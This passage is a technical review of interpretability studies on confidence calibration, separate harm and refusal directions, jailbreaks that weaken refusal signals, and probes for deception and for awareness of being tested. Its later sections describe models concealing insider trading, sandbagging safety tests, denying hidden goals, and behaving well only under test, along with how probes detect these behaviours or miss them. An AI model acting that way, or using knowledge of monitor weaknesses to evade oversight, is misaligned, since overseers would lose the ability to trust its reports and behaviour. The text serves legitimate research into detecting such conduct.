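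### Stored at the newline

Stated confidence might still draw on an assessment that the model made earlier. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues investigated this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), mainly using Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They showed the model a trivia question, its own earlier answer, a newline, instructions for rating the answer, and finally "Confidence:". The model replied with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

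The model could compute its confidence at the final colon, after the request for a rating, or it could assess the answer while processing it and store the result. The newline after the answer helps distinguish these possibilities because it comes before the request. A token cannot attend to later tokens, so the newline's vector cannot depend on the request for a rating.

Kumaran and colleagues built a steering direction from the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. They used only correct answers, so the direction didn't simply separate right from wrong. Stated confidence rose when they added the direction at the newline and fell when they subtracted it, with the strongest effect at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the newline had no effect.

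For the patching experiment, they took answers that the model had rated highly and replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other trials. Stated confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original vector at one token and one layer, and measured

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

Restoring the newline worked best at layer 25, about 42% of the way through the model, and recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. For example, if confidence had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, this would bring it back to about 0.24. Restoring the token after the newline recovered −1.4%, or effectively nothing. Restoring the final colon, where the model produces its rating, recovered nearly all the lost confidence, but only in later layers, with a sharp rise after layer 30.

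Kumaran and colleagues swapped newline vectors between unrelated questions to test whether the newline held an assessment of the answer or the answer's content. A vector from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence answer. These changes were larger than the disruption caused by swapping vectors between trials of similar confidence. The effect peaked at layer 26.

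To follow the information from token to token, the researchers blocked attention over 12 layers at a time, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Stopping the newline from attending to the answer changed about 20% of the ratings, with the largest effect around layers 22 to 28. Stopping the colon from attending to the newline changed about 21%, with the largest effect around layers 30 to 36. Stopping the colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. So the model seems to collect the assessment at the newline first, then retrieve it at the colon at roughly 50% to 60% depth.

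The stored assessment also reflects more than how probable the model found its own words. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the newline's vector explained a further 38%. The vector's added contribution peaked around layer 40, well after the layers where steering worked best. Probes could also read confidence at tokens where steering did nothing, another case of readable information with no detectable effect on the output.

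The main weakness is that the effects are small. A recovery of 24% means that most of the confidence comes through other routes, and the 21% of ratings that changed is only about twice the share in the control. With the original, longer prompt, stopping the colon from attending to the newline had no effect, perhaps because the hundred or so tokens of instructions in between had already picked up the information. When Kumaran and colleagues stopped every later token from attending to the newline, about 20% of ratings changed. The pattern did recur with other question sets and in Qwen2.5-7B. In Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before answering, restoring the newline worked but disabling it had no effect, and the end of the written reasoning held about as much information on confidence as the newline did.

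Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models assess their answers automatically. Their experiments show that the assessment precedes the request for a rating. However, the prompt opened by telling the model that it would see a question and an answer it had given before, which may itself lead it to assess the answer. Finding out whether a model does this in an ordinary conversation would require a test without that opening line.

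### Do uncertainty and recall share the same parts?

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SCIURus* that uncertainty arises in the same parts of the network that retrieve facts. Their evidence seems to conflict with the idea that a model assesses its confidence separately. Using eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, they generated 32 answers per question and trained a probe to predict the share that were correct. The probe read the last layer at the end of the question, before the answer.

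They then ran causal tracing, with zeros in place of the subject's embeddings, and restored one activation at a time. If recall and uncertainty share the same parts, each restoration should recover both by the same proportion:

(m restored − m corrupted) / (m clean − m corrupted) ≈ (p restored − p corrupted) / (p clean − p corrupted)

Here m is the probability of the right answer's first token and p is the probe's output. In most cases, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in m. The important activations clustered at the subject and at the last token, as Meng and colleagues had also found. Switching off one attention or feed-forward block at a time also tended to affect accuracy and the probe's output together, more than chance would predict in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set. This relationship was weaker, explaining a median of 33% of the variation.

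Some of this overlap would occur even if the model used a separate mechanism to estimate uncertainty. If late layers contained a mechanism that checks how clearly a fact has been recalled, damaging the recall would still reduce the probe's output, because the mechanism would have less to check. Switching off whole blocks also cannot distinguish two mechanisms in the same block. Still, the evidence makes it unlikely that the model estimates its chances of answering recall questions correctly without using the recall itself.

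In one exception, restoring the token "Google" in "What is the owner of Google Street View?" made the right answer less likely but raised the probe's confidence. Teplica and colleagues often saw this when the answer appeared in the question, and suggest that models may suppress words that have just appeared in the input to avoid copying them by mistake. Information about uncertainty and information about the answer also often reached the last token through attention in different layers.

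Timing explains most of the conflict with Kumaran and colleagues. Teplica and colleagues measured a model's prospects of answering correctly before it answered. Kumaran and colleagues also intervened at the token just before the answer, which did not change the confidence the model later stated. A model could therefore have one signal, closely tied to recall, about whether it is likely to know something, and later assess the answer it gave.

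Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, compared stated confidence with recall more directly, in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They took wrong answers that the models had rated with high confidence and replaced them with the right answers, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. They traced which connections pushed the model towards high confidence numbers instead of low ones at the last token of the prompt. These connections were mainly in the middle-to-late layers, including the feed-forward networks in layers 24 to 35 of Qwen's 36. The connections for recalling facts followed a longer path through the early and middle layers. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reduced the preference for high numbers by 74% to 79%.

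Zhao and colleagues conclude that the mechanism responds to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is right. This may be partly because they traced only cases in which substituting the right answer sharply lowered the model's confidence, whereas a good assessment would raise it. Their controls with other substituted answers support the conclusion more broadly, but the selected cases are a poor guide to how stated confidence normally arises.

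Steering ten of the components against overconfidence reduced calibration error on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. Much of this improvement could come from lowering every rating towards the average accuracy, because rating every answer at the average accuracy also gives a low calibration error. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) used training instead, which cut calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 with almost no change in accuracy. The logit lens showed the effect of training in the late layers, at the token where the model states its confidence.

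### Calibration in the last layers

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence without asking for it, by looking at the probability the model gives to its chosen answer. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, tracked how well this probability matched accuracy at each layer. They gave Phi-2, a small 32-layer model, four-option multiple-choice questions and applied the logit lens after every layer.

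Accuracy stayed near 25%, the level expected from guessing, until about layer 22, then rose and levelled off by layer 26. Calibration error increased after layer 25, peaked around layer 28 and then fell until the final layer. So over the last few layers, the model kept choosing much the same answers while its probabilities moved closer to its real accuracy. Joshi and colleagues call this a confidence correction phase and report similar trends in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

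The low error in early layers is no achievement, since a layer that gives each option 25% and is right 25% of the time is well calibrated by default. Only the late fall needs explaining. To test whether the last layers actively adjust confidence, Joshi and colleagues averaged the direction in which layers 29, 30 and 31 moved the residual stream:

c = ⅓(c₂₉ + c₃₀ + c₃₁), where cᵢ = (hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁) / ‖hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁‖

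Here hᵢ is the residual stream after layer i. Adding a small amount of c lowered Phi-2's calibration error without reducing accuracy, and a direction taken from humanities questions also worked on other subjects and on TruthfulQA. It did not carry over to Mistral or Llama-2. The direction contains everything the last three layers do on average, so the experiment doesn't isolate a mechanism dedicated to confidence. The logit lens may also exaggerate confidence at layer 28, and repeating the experiment with a tuned lens would help rule this out.

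*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) trained probes to decide when models that read text in images should decline to answer. On three of four datasets, the probes did best in intermediate layers, around 15 to 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and got worse towards the output. The probes measured how well the activations separate right answers from wrong ones, while Joshi and colleagues measured how closely the model's probabilities match its accuracy. Late layers could therefore improve calibration while making right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

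The correction phase was clearest on questions that test knowledge. On reasoning questions, accuracy rose gradually through the layers, so Joshi and colleagues could not separate better calibration from better answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect a difference between the two kinds of question. It argues that a base model will be well calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Step-by-step reasoning can prevent this prediction, because the distribution may depend on steps the model has not yet written.

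Confident mistakes also become visible late. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) applied the logit lens to wrong answers that models gave with at least 95% probability, and found that the models settled on them only in the last 15% of their layers. This timing probably isn't a sign of error. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* used a tuned lens on five models and 12 datasets, and found that the probability of the final answer developed across the layers in much the same way whether the model was certain or not.

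## Recognising harm and writing a refusal

A chat model's reply to a request can differ from its internal judgment of whether the request is harmful. If someone asks how to kill a Python process, a model might refuse because of the word "kill" even though its activations represent the request as harmless. It might also help with a fraud that its activations represent as harmful. Researchers therefore measure separately whether a model represents a request as harmful and whether it is about to refuse. Intent here means the user's intent, not a model's own intent to deceive.

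### Two tokens with different information

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, drew this distinction by reading activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which follows the markers that the chat template adds to start the model's turn. The activations at both tokens can reflect the full request.

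Researchers compared a model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused, with two clusters of activations. One cluster came from harmful requests that the model refused, and the other from harmless requests that it answered. At the end of the request, the harmful requests it had answered lay closer to the harmful cluster, and the harmless requests it had refused lay closer to the harmless one. At the end of the prompt, the mistakes were grouped by the model's response instead, so the answered harmful requests lay closer to the harmless cluster and the refused harmless requests lay closer to the harmful one.

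The harm direction from the first token and the refusal direction from the second had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates don't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the two should have opposite effects. They told the model that a user wants to make a cake and asked it to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

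In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a commenter objected that "No" is an answer to this question, not a refusal. The authors agreed that their refusal direction may be shallow, producing words of refusal rather than a decision to decline. The causal evidence for the harm direction is also mixed. In a similar test by Reblitz-Richardson (2026), reported in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it flipped 23% at first, but none in a stricter version of the test that compared it with random pushes of equal size.

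### Harmful intent or alarming words

Harmful and harmless requests usually differ in wording as well as intent. Matched pairs reduce the difference in wording. For example, requests for tutorials on repairing and on exploiting security flaws share most of their words. Tsatsos found that harm probes clearly beat a text-only baseline on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. But the probes lost much of that advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

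Measuring a harm direction at the last token of the request is also risky, because that token varies between requests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the token that ended the instruction explained the readings along the harm direction. If most harmful examples in a dataset end in full stops and most harmless ones end in question marks, a direction read at that token could be detecting punctuation rather than harm.

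The depth at which harm is most readable is also imprecise, since Tsatsos's best layer changed with the training set. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that malicious and harmless prompts are easiest to separate about two thirds of the way through the layers in three models, including Llama-3.1-8B. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad measured how far the last token's activations extend along the harm direction and found that, for harmful prompts, this distance keeps rising with depth and peaks at the last layer. But the residual stream vector usually gets longer as layers add to it, so a greater distance need not make the two kinds of prompt easier to separate.

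### What changes when refusals weaken

Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can make a chat model refuse less even when the new examples are harmless. The model might no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them but no longer act on the difference. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested these two explanations by training harm probes on eight chat models and applying them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

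They measured how much of each probe's separation survived:

separation = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / spread of scores

retention = separation after fine-tuning / separation before

At the last token of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token of the prompt, median retention was 0.87 in versions that had kept refusing and 0.38 in versions whose refusals had weakened. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests had stayed in place.

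Fine-tuning could disturb any property read from the last token of the prompt, since the model starts computing its answer there. Cao and colleagues checked this with a probe for request length. The probe's retention at that token was 0.72 where refusals held up and 0.58 where they weakened. So fine-tuning disturbs the token in general, but the harm reading fell much more sharply when refusals weakened.

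The two groups of models diverged only at the end of the prompt, at 30% to 69% depth depending on the model. At the end of the request, retention stayed near 1 in every layer, so the choice of token mattered more than the choice of layer. Reporting only AUROC would have hidden most of the change, because the probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones at the end of the prompt, with an AUROC of at least 0.981.

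### Harm and refusal across languages

Many models refuse a harmful request in English but comply with it in a less widely used language. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, looked for the cause in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It is a mixture-of-experts model: all but one of its layers contain 128 alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and send each token through six of them. They used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, in six languages.

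| Measure (layers count from 0) | Early | Middle | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for the language (chance is 17%) | 99.6% (layer 1) | 40% (layer 11) | 96% (layer 18) |
| Size of the change that accompanies refusal | 2.2 (layer 4) | 13.7 (layer 11) | 81.7 (layer 18) |
| Overlap of harm-related experts, English and Indian languages | | 0.43 (layer 11) | 0.03 (layer 18) |

In the middle of the network, information about the language fades but doesn't disappear, and harm becomes readable. At layer 11 (63% depth), the harm directions for different Indian languages had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English direction. The model therefore seems to recognise harm in much the same way in all six languages, although the signal is stronger in English.

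Kompella and Mahajan compared activations from runs where the model refused with those from runs where it complied, taken at the point where the model gives its verdict. The difference grew 37-fold between layers 4 and 18. Some of this growth probably has nothing to do with refusal, because they describe layer 18 as an outlier in vector length, and long vectors inflate differences of every kind. Dividing the difference by the typical vector length at each layer would give a fairer comparison.

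The experts that respond to harm also become almost entirely different between languages by the last layer. The researchers suggest this as a possible explanation for why a model recognises harm in Tamil as well as in English but refuses less reliably in Tamil.

They then added the harm direction at layer 10 and used the logit lens to track the log probability of refusal words. They describe the effect as decaying within about two layers, but the decline in their figures is somewhat slower. The increase in log probability was 1.70 at layer 10, 1.62 at layer 12 and 0.62 at layer 14, and by the output the probability was lower than without steering. The effect also didn't reach the output when they added the direction at several layers in one pass. This test measures only refusal words, so the harm signal itself could last longer.

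The result changed when Kompella and Mahajan added the direction again for every token the model wrote. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests that it would otherwise have answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding random directions of equal size produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases. The success rate was 93% at layer 8 but 29% at layer 14. Recognising harm therefore influences refusal in this model, but the influence builds up over many tokens. They ran this test only on Sarvam-30B, so the same may not hold for models that answer immediately.

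### Where the refusal is written

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, separated recognition from refusal in 18 pairs of base and instruction-trained models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They applied the logit lens before and after every attention step and every feed-forward network, and calculated

refusal evidence = log Σ exp(scores of refusal words) − log Σ exp(scores of compliance words)

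A component "writes" refusal if it raises this quantity more for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Attention in the early layers contributed most to making harm readable, and feed-forward networks near the end wrote most of the refusal.

Harm was already readable in the base models, and instruction training did not consistently make it more readable. But after training, the feed-forward networks wrote more refusal in all 18 pairs, and the median share written by the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%.

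The logit lens's bias towards late layers could exaggerate this pattern. Weng and colleagues compared refusal words with 16 other sets of words and ruled out the possibility that the late layers simply push harder towards every word. After training, the feed-forward networks wrote 4.2 times as strongly towards refusal words as towards the others, compared with 1.1 times before training. Earlier layers could still prepare a refusal in a form that doesn't yet resemble any word.

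Reblitz-Richardson's results suggest that some models do determine whether to refuse at an earlier layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing how harmful the request appeared in the activations no longer shifted refusal in a consistent direction by layer 16, halfway through the model. In OLMo-3-7B, such changes still affected refusal at the layer where the refusal signal was read. Llama may therefore determine whether to refuse in its middle layers and produce the words of the refusal much later, as models often do with recalled facts.

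In six models that reason before answering, Weng and colleagues found that harm remained readable throughout the reasoning, but refusal writing stayed weak until it jumped at the start of the answer. A study that sampled only the middle of the reasoning would therefore find recognition of harm but little refusal writing, whichever layer it examined.

Late refusal signals aren't specific to harm. Kazei studied Qwen3-1.7B's refusals of factual questions and found that a probe separating refusals from wrong answers improved through the last layer, while correctness was most readable in the middle layers. These results fit a sequence in which a judgment comes before an action. They do not directly support a divide between facts and judgments, because harm is itself a judgment and becomes readable before the refusal does.

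### Harm recognised, request answered

Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, studied versions of Llama-3-8B that save computation by skipping some later layers for some tokens. On one set of harmful requests, the ordinary model gave harmful answers 8% of the time, while a layer-skipping version did so 42% of the time.

The model still recognised harm despite the skipping. A probe for harm at the last token of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16 of 32. For 62 of 200 harmful requests, the request registered as harmful at layer 20 but the model still gave a harmful answer.

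Restoring the skipped layers while the model read the prompt cut harmful answers from 42% to 10%, while restoring them only as it wrote its answer lowered the rate to 36%. On a set of prompts that produced harmful answers half the time, restoring either layer 18 or layer 20 while the model read the prompt lowered the rate to 22%, but restoring layer 32 made no difference. The layers that mattered most came shortly after the one where harm was already easy to detect.

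Li and Harris also skipped or restored a single later layer for individual requests. Skipping one turned six refusals into harmful answers and left 170 unchanged, and restoring one turned a harmful answer into a refusal. A single later layer can therefore determine whether the model refuses, but it rarely does. The evidence is stronger for the later layers as a group, though even that comes from models whose designers had adapted the layers for skipping.

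In another example, researchers copied the layer-16 activations from a request about exploiting security flaws into a matching request about repairing them. The model first declined to provide tutorials, then outlined how to repair the flaws. The copied activations added a refusal without changing the task, although one example can't show how often this happens.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, can interfere with either signal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds. One weakened only the refusal signal, another weakened the harm signal, and the third weakened both. In all three cases, harm became at least partly readable again once the model was writing a harmful answer, but this was too late to stop the answer.

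Chua and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B so that harmful requests would activate both directions together. This reduced the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak from 43% to 9%, while ordinary training on the same examples reduced it to 16%. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than it did after ordinary training. These results suggest that a weak link between recognition and refusal causes some of the failures, although the new method also included training on refusals.

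### Aligned or perpendicular?

Findings differ on how similar the harm and refusal directions are. Chua and colleagues found them most similar around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and least similar between layers 20 and 28. Kompella and Mahajan found them nearly perpendicular at every layer of Sarvam-30B. The table shows how the researchers obtained the directions for each comparison.

| Model | Harm direction | Refusal direction | Cosine similarity |
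|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | harmful minus harmless, end of request | harmful minus harmless, end of prompt | highest near layer 12, lowest at layers 20–28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | harmful minus harmless, end of request | harmful minus harmless, end of prompt | 0.05 to 0.17 in most layers |
| Sarvam-30B | harmful minus harmless, in the prompt | refused minus complied, at the verdict | at most 0.10 |
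| GPT-OSS-20B | end of request | end of request, overlapping examples | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | end of request | further downstream | 0.16 |

The GPT-OSS rows, from Reblitz-Richardson, show how much the choice of token can matter. Reblitz-Richardson calls the value of 0.98 close to tautological, because both directions came from overlapping examples at the same token. Cao and colleagues' results also suggest that token position matters, since they found a large difference between the two tokens with the same requests and the same kind of probe.

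However, token position can't be the whole explanation, because Chua and colleagues also read their two directions at different tokens, and the directions still aligned near layer 12 in Llama. The same method showed no peak in alignment in Qwen2.5-7B, so the model matters as well. Llama's middle layers may copy the harm signal to the end of the prompt before later layers turn it into a refusal, but Chua and colleagues did not test this.

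Even at a fixed token and layer, the refusal direction depends on the choice of examples. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal at one token in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. At the same layer, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a similarity of 0.25 between the direction for refusing harmful requests and the direction for refusing requests about the model itself. The direction for harmful requests had a similarity of only 0.68 with the usual refusal direction, which is computed by comparing harmful requests with ordinary ones.

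Two directions with low similarity can still affect behaviour in nearly the same way. Joad and colleagues steered along each of their 11 directions and got nearly the same trade-off, with more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The main difference was in how the model phrased its refusals.

The way researchers subtract averages can also build a similarity into the result. For activations recorded during the answer, Chua and colleagues used

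harm direction ∝ harmful answers − harmless answers

refusal direction ∝ refusals − harmful answers

The average for harmful answers appears in both lines with opposite signs, so if the three averages were equally far apart, the cosine similarity would be −0.5 rather than zero. The values measured at layer 27, 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, are further from that baseline than from zero.

Since Chua and colleagues and Kompella and Mahajan used different models, tokens and examples, their disagreement has no single established cause. An experiment on one model could separate the last two factors by using the four groups of requests that Zhao and colleagues collected:

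harm = ½[(harmful, refused − harmless, refused) + (harmful, answered − harmless, answered)]

refusal = ½[(harmful, refused − harmful, answered) + (harmless, refused − harmless, answered)]

Each direction holds the other property fixed, much as Lu separated correctness from a model's opinion. If the four averages were equally far apart, the two directions would have a similarity of exactly zero. Researchers could compute both directions at both tokens in every layer. If the way the directions were constructed caused the disagreement, the layer-12 alignment in Llama should disappear under this design. If the choice of token caused it, each direction should change substantially between the end of the request and the end of the prompt, even though the examples stay the same.

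## Deceptive intent, awareness of tests and model size

A probe for harm detects what a user wants, but researchers would also like to detect whether a model intends to deceive and whether it has noticed that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test could behave well only while the test lasts. Model size matters because most experiments use small models, while the largest models cause the most concern. One 2026 study found that awareness of tests is easiest to read in the last layers of some small models but in the first layers of larger ones. Most other evidence on size shows no such shift, and probes that work best in the earliest layers may be detecting the wording of the prompts.

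### One statement, two instructions

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, train deception probes much as Bajwa and Poesio did, on identical statements that follow either an honest or a deceptive instruction. The probe learns to classify which instruction preceded the statement. It uses every token of the statement except the last five, so in "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" it leaves out the words that make the statement true or false.

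Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such a probe detects an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But the training label records only which instruction the model received, and a model could represent an instruction to deceive without intending to follow it.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained similar probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. According to a Paper Notes summary, the models may have answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the cases where they were told to lie, and this did not affect the probes' AUROC. A probe that flags these correct answers is detecting the instruction to lie, or at most a failed attempt to follow it.

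Deception that looks unlike the training examples is a better test of whether a probe detects intent. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They trained one probe on contrasting instructions and another on simple role-play, then applied them to responses in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety tests. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe flagged 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

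These results are hard to explain if the probe detects only the wording of its training instructions. But the probe sometimes responds to deception as a topic, and Apollo Research, which published it, gives an example where it fires on an honest response. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) repeated the role-play test with a probe at layer 22 of 80. That probe had an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 87% of the deceptive responses at the same false alarm rate.

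Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the question of intent by looking for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, mostly ones where the text alone shows whether the model is contradicting something it has been told. They then tested the probes on two versions of a model that both denied having the same hidden goal, but one was lying. The transcripts had the same structure, yet one of the probes separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. A text-only baseline could hardly separate them, although other differences between the two versions might have helped the probe.

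Natarajan and colleagues also measured how much the choice of layer affects probe performance. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different instructions, statements, tokens and layers. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the layer only 2.7%. In Llama-3.3-70B the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%. The Gemma probes used only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, so the 2.7% doesn't cover the first half of that model.

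The training instructions mattered because different kinds of deception need different probes. On one set of questions, where the model knew the facts but was under pressure to lie, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing. A probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697.

### A direction that rotates across layers

Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) studied deception probes in twelve models. They found that the deception direction rotates across layers, and that combining probes from several layers detects cases that single-layer probes miss.

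Rotation alone does not make a single-layer probe worse. Each layer has its own probe, which can follow the direction wherever it points. It does mean that researchers can't train a probe at one layer and expect it to work at a distant one. Combining layers helps when their probes make different mistakes. Suppose each of n probes separates honest from deceptive responses by d standard deviations, and the errors of any two probes have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their scores gives

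combined separation = d · √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With d = 1 and normally distributed scores, one probe has an AUROC of 0.76. Six probes together reach 0.86 if ρ is 0.3, but only 0.77 if ρ is 0.9. Combining probes therefore helps more when their errors differ more. Rotation suggests that the errors differ but does not guarantee it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also combine layers, using six evenly spaced from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. Their simplest version averages separate linear probes, and their most complex one is a small transformer that operates across both tokens and layers. Detection improved as the models grew, but because the probes use all six layers together, this doesn't show whether the signal moved to different layers.

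In Kumar's results, a deception probe limited to the first principal component had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while one with at least five components recovered the signal. An ordinary linear probe, which also uses just one direction, reached at least 0.998. The weak result from the first component therefore shows only that the linear probe's direction isn't the one along which the activations vary most, although Kumar takes the need for more components as evidence against a single deception direction.

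Failures to transfer are better evidence. A probe trained on one kind of deception often did badly on another, and Kumar checked whether it was reading the wrong layer. Paper Notes reports that retraining the probe at the best layer for the new kind lowered the AUROC by 0.048 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.028 in the 27-billion one, so the choice of layer did not explain the failure. Anthropic describes a similar failure on its Alignment Science Blog, in models it fine-tuned to report their own lies. Their AUROC was 0.95 on the kinds of lie they were trained on but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, even though a fine-tuned model can use every layer.

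Another apparent effect of size in Kumar's tests disappeared with more varied training data. When the models wrote in unfamiliar styles, such as pirate speech or slang, the probes' average AUROC was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion one. Kumar then added four styles to the training data and tested the probes on four others. The scores rose to 0.979 and 0.983, so the larger model had not lost the signal.

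The best layers for Kumar's probes were at 31%, 97%, 48% and 44% depth, from the smallest model to the largest. These figures show no trend, and they would be weak evidence of one anyway, because every best layer scored at least 0.998 and tiny differences determined which layer came first in each model.

### Awareness of tests in eleven models

Deception and awareness of tests can be hard to study separately. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish tests from ordinary use. On existing deception datasets, one probe classified all the insider-trading examples and 94% of the deliberate-underperformance examples as tests. In some datasets, deceptive responses also looked more test-like than honest ones, so a probe for one property might partly detect the other.

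Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, applied the same general method to eleven models. Manek took 203 pairs of prepared examples, each with an appended answer, such as A or B, that labelled the example as a test or as deployment. The direction at each layer is the average difference at the answer token:

v = average(test answers) − average(deployment answers), rescaled to length one

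Manek then scored 400 texts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from tests and half from deployment. A text's score is the average of h · v over all its tokens, where h is the residual stream at a given token. Manek also asked each model directly whether each text came from a test. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Peak depth | AUROC at peak | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
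| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33% | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 96% | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1% | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.1% | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 88.5% | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.6% | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 30.4% | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.5% | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43% | 0.694 | 51.5% |

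In Qwen2.5, the peak moves from near the end of the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models to the first layer of the 14-billion model and the second layer of the 32-billion model. The smallest Qwen2.5 model is an exception, with its peak 33% of the way through its layers. Gemma's peak also moves earlier in the largest model, while both Llama models peak between 37% and 43% of the way through. Manek suggests that small models may pick up local cues that become readable only after much processing, while larger models may represent the whole prompt's context in a form that is readable early.

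The strength of the signal does not rise steadily with model size either. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that awareness of tests follows a power law in model size, based on 15 models from four families. But Manek's AUROCs go up and down with size within Qwen and fall with size within Gemma. Comparing only one or two sizes per family could hide such changes.

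### What a first-layer probe can detect

Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention step. Under Manek's stated numbering, the peak for Qwen2.5-14B is therefore at the input to the first layer, where the residual stream contains only token embeddings and no token has received information from the others. If the numbering starts at zero, one layer has run before the peak in the 14-billion-parameter model and two in the 32-billion-parameter model.

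The embedding of an answer token depends only on the answer. If the answers are the letters A and B, and A marks a test in a share p of the pairs, the average difference at this point is

(2p − 1) · (embedding of A − embedding of B)

After rescaling to length one, p affects only the direction's sign, so the 203 pairs contribute nothing else to it. (The difference can't be zero, because p would have to be exactly one half and 203 is odd.) A text's score is the average of fixed weights, one for each token, regardless of order. This is effectively a text-only baseline. An AUROC of 0.754 would then show that the test and deployment texts use somewhat different words, which requires no awareness from the model. The first layer's input also couldn't hold an abstract representation of the whole prompt, which Manek's interpretation requires.

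The scoring also makes it unclear which layer is best. Manek's direction points towards tests, so texts from tests should score higher. But Manek treats deployment as the positive class when calculating the AUROC, so values above 0.5 mean that the deployment texts scored higher. Manek warns against reading meaning into the sign, because the probe learns from answer tokens and then averages over whole prompts. Manek doesn't describe flipping values below 0.5. Unless the code does this, a layer that ranked 90% of the pairs in the intended order would get an AUROC of 0.1 and could not be chosen as the peak.

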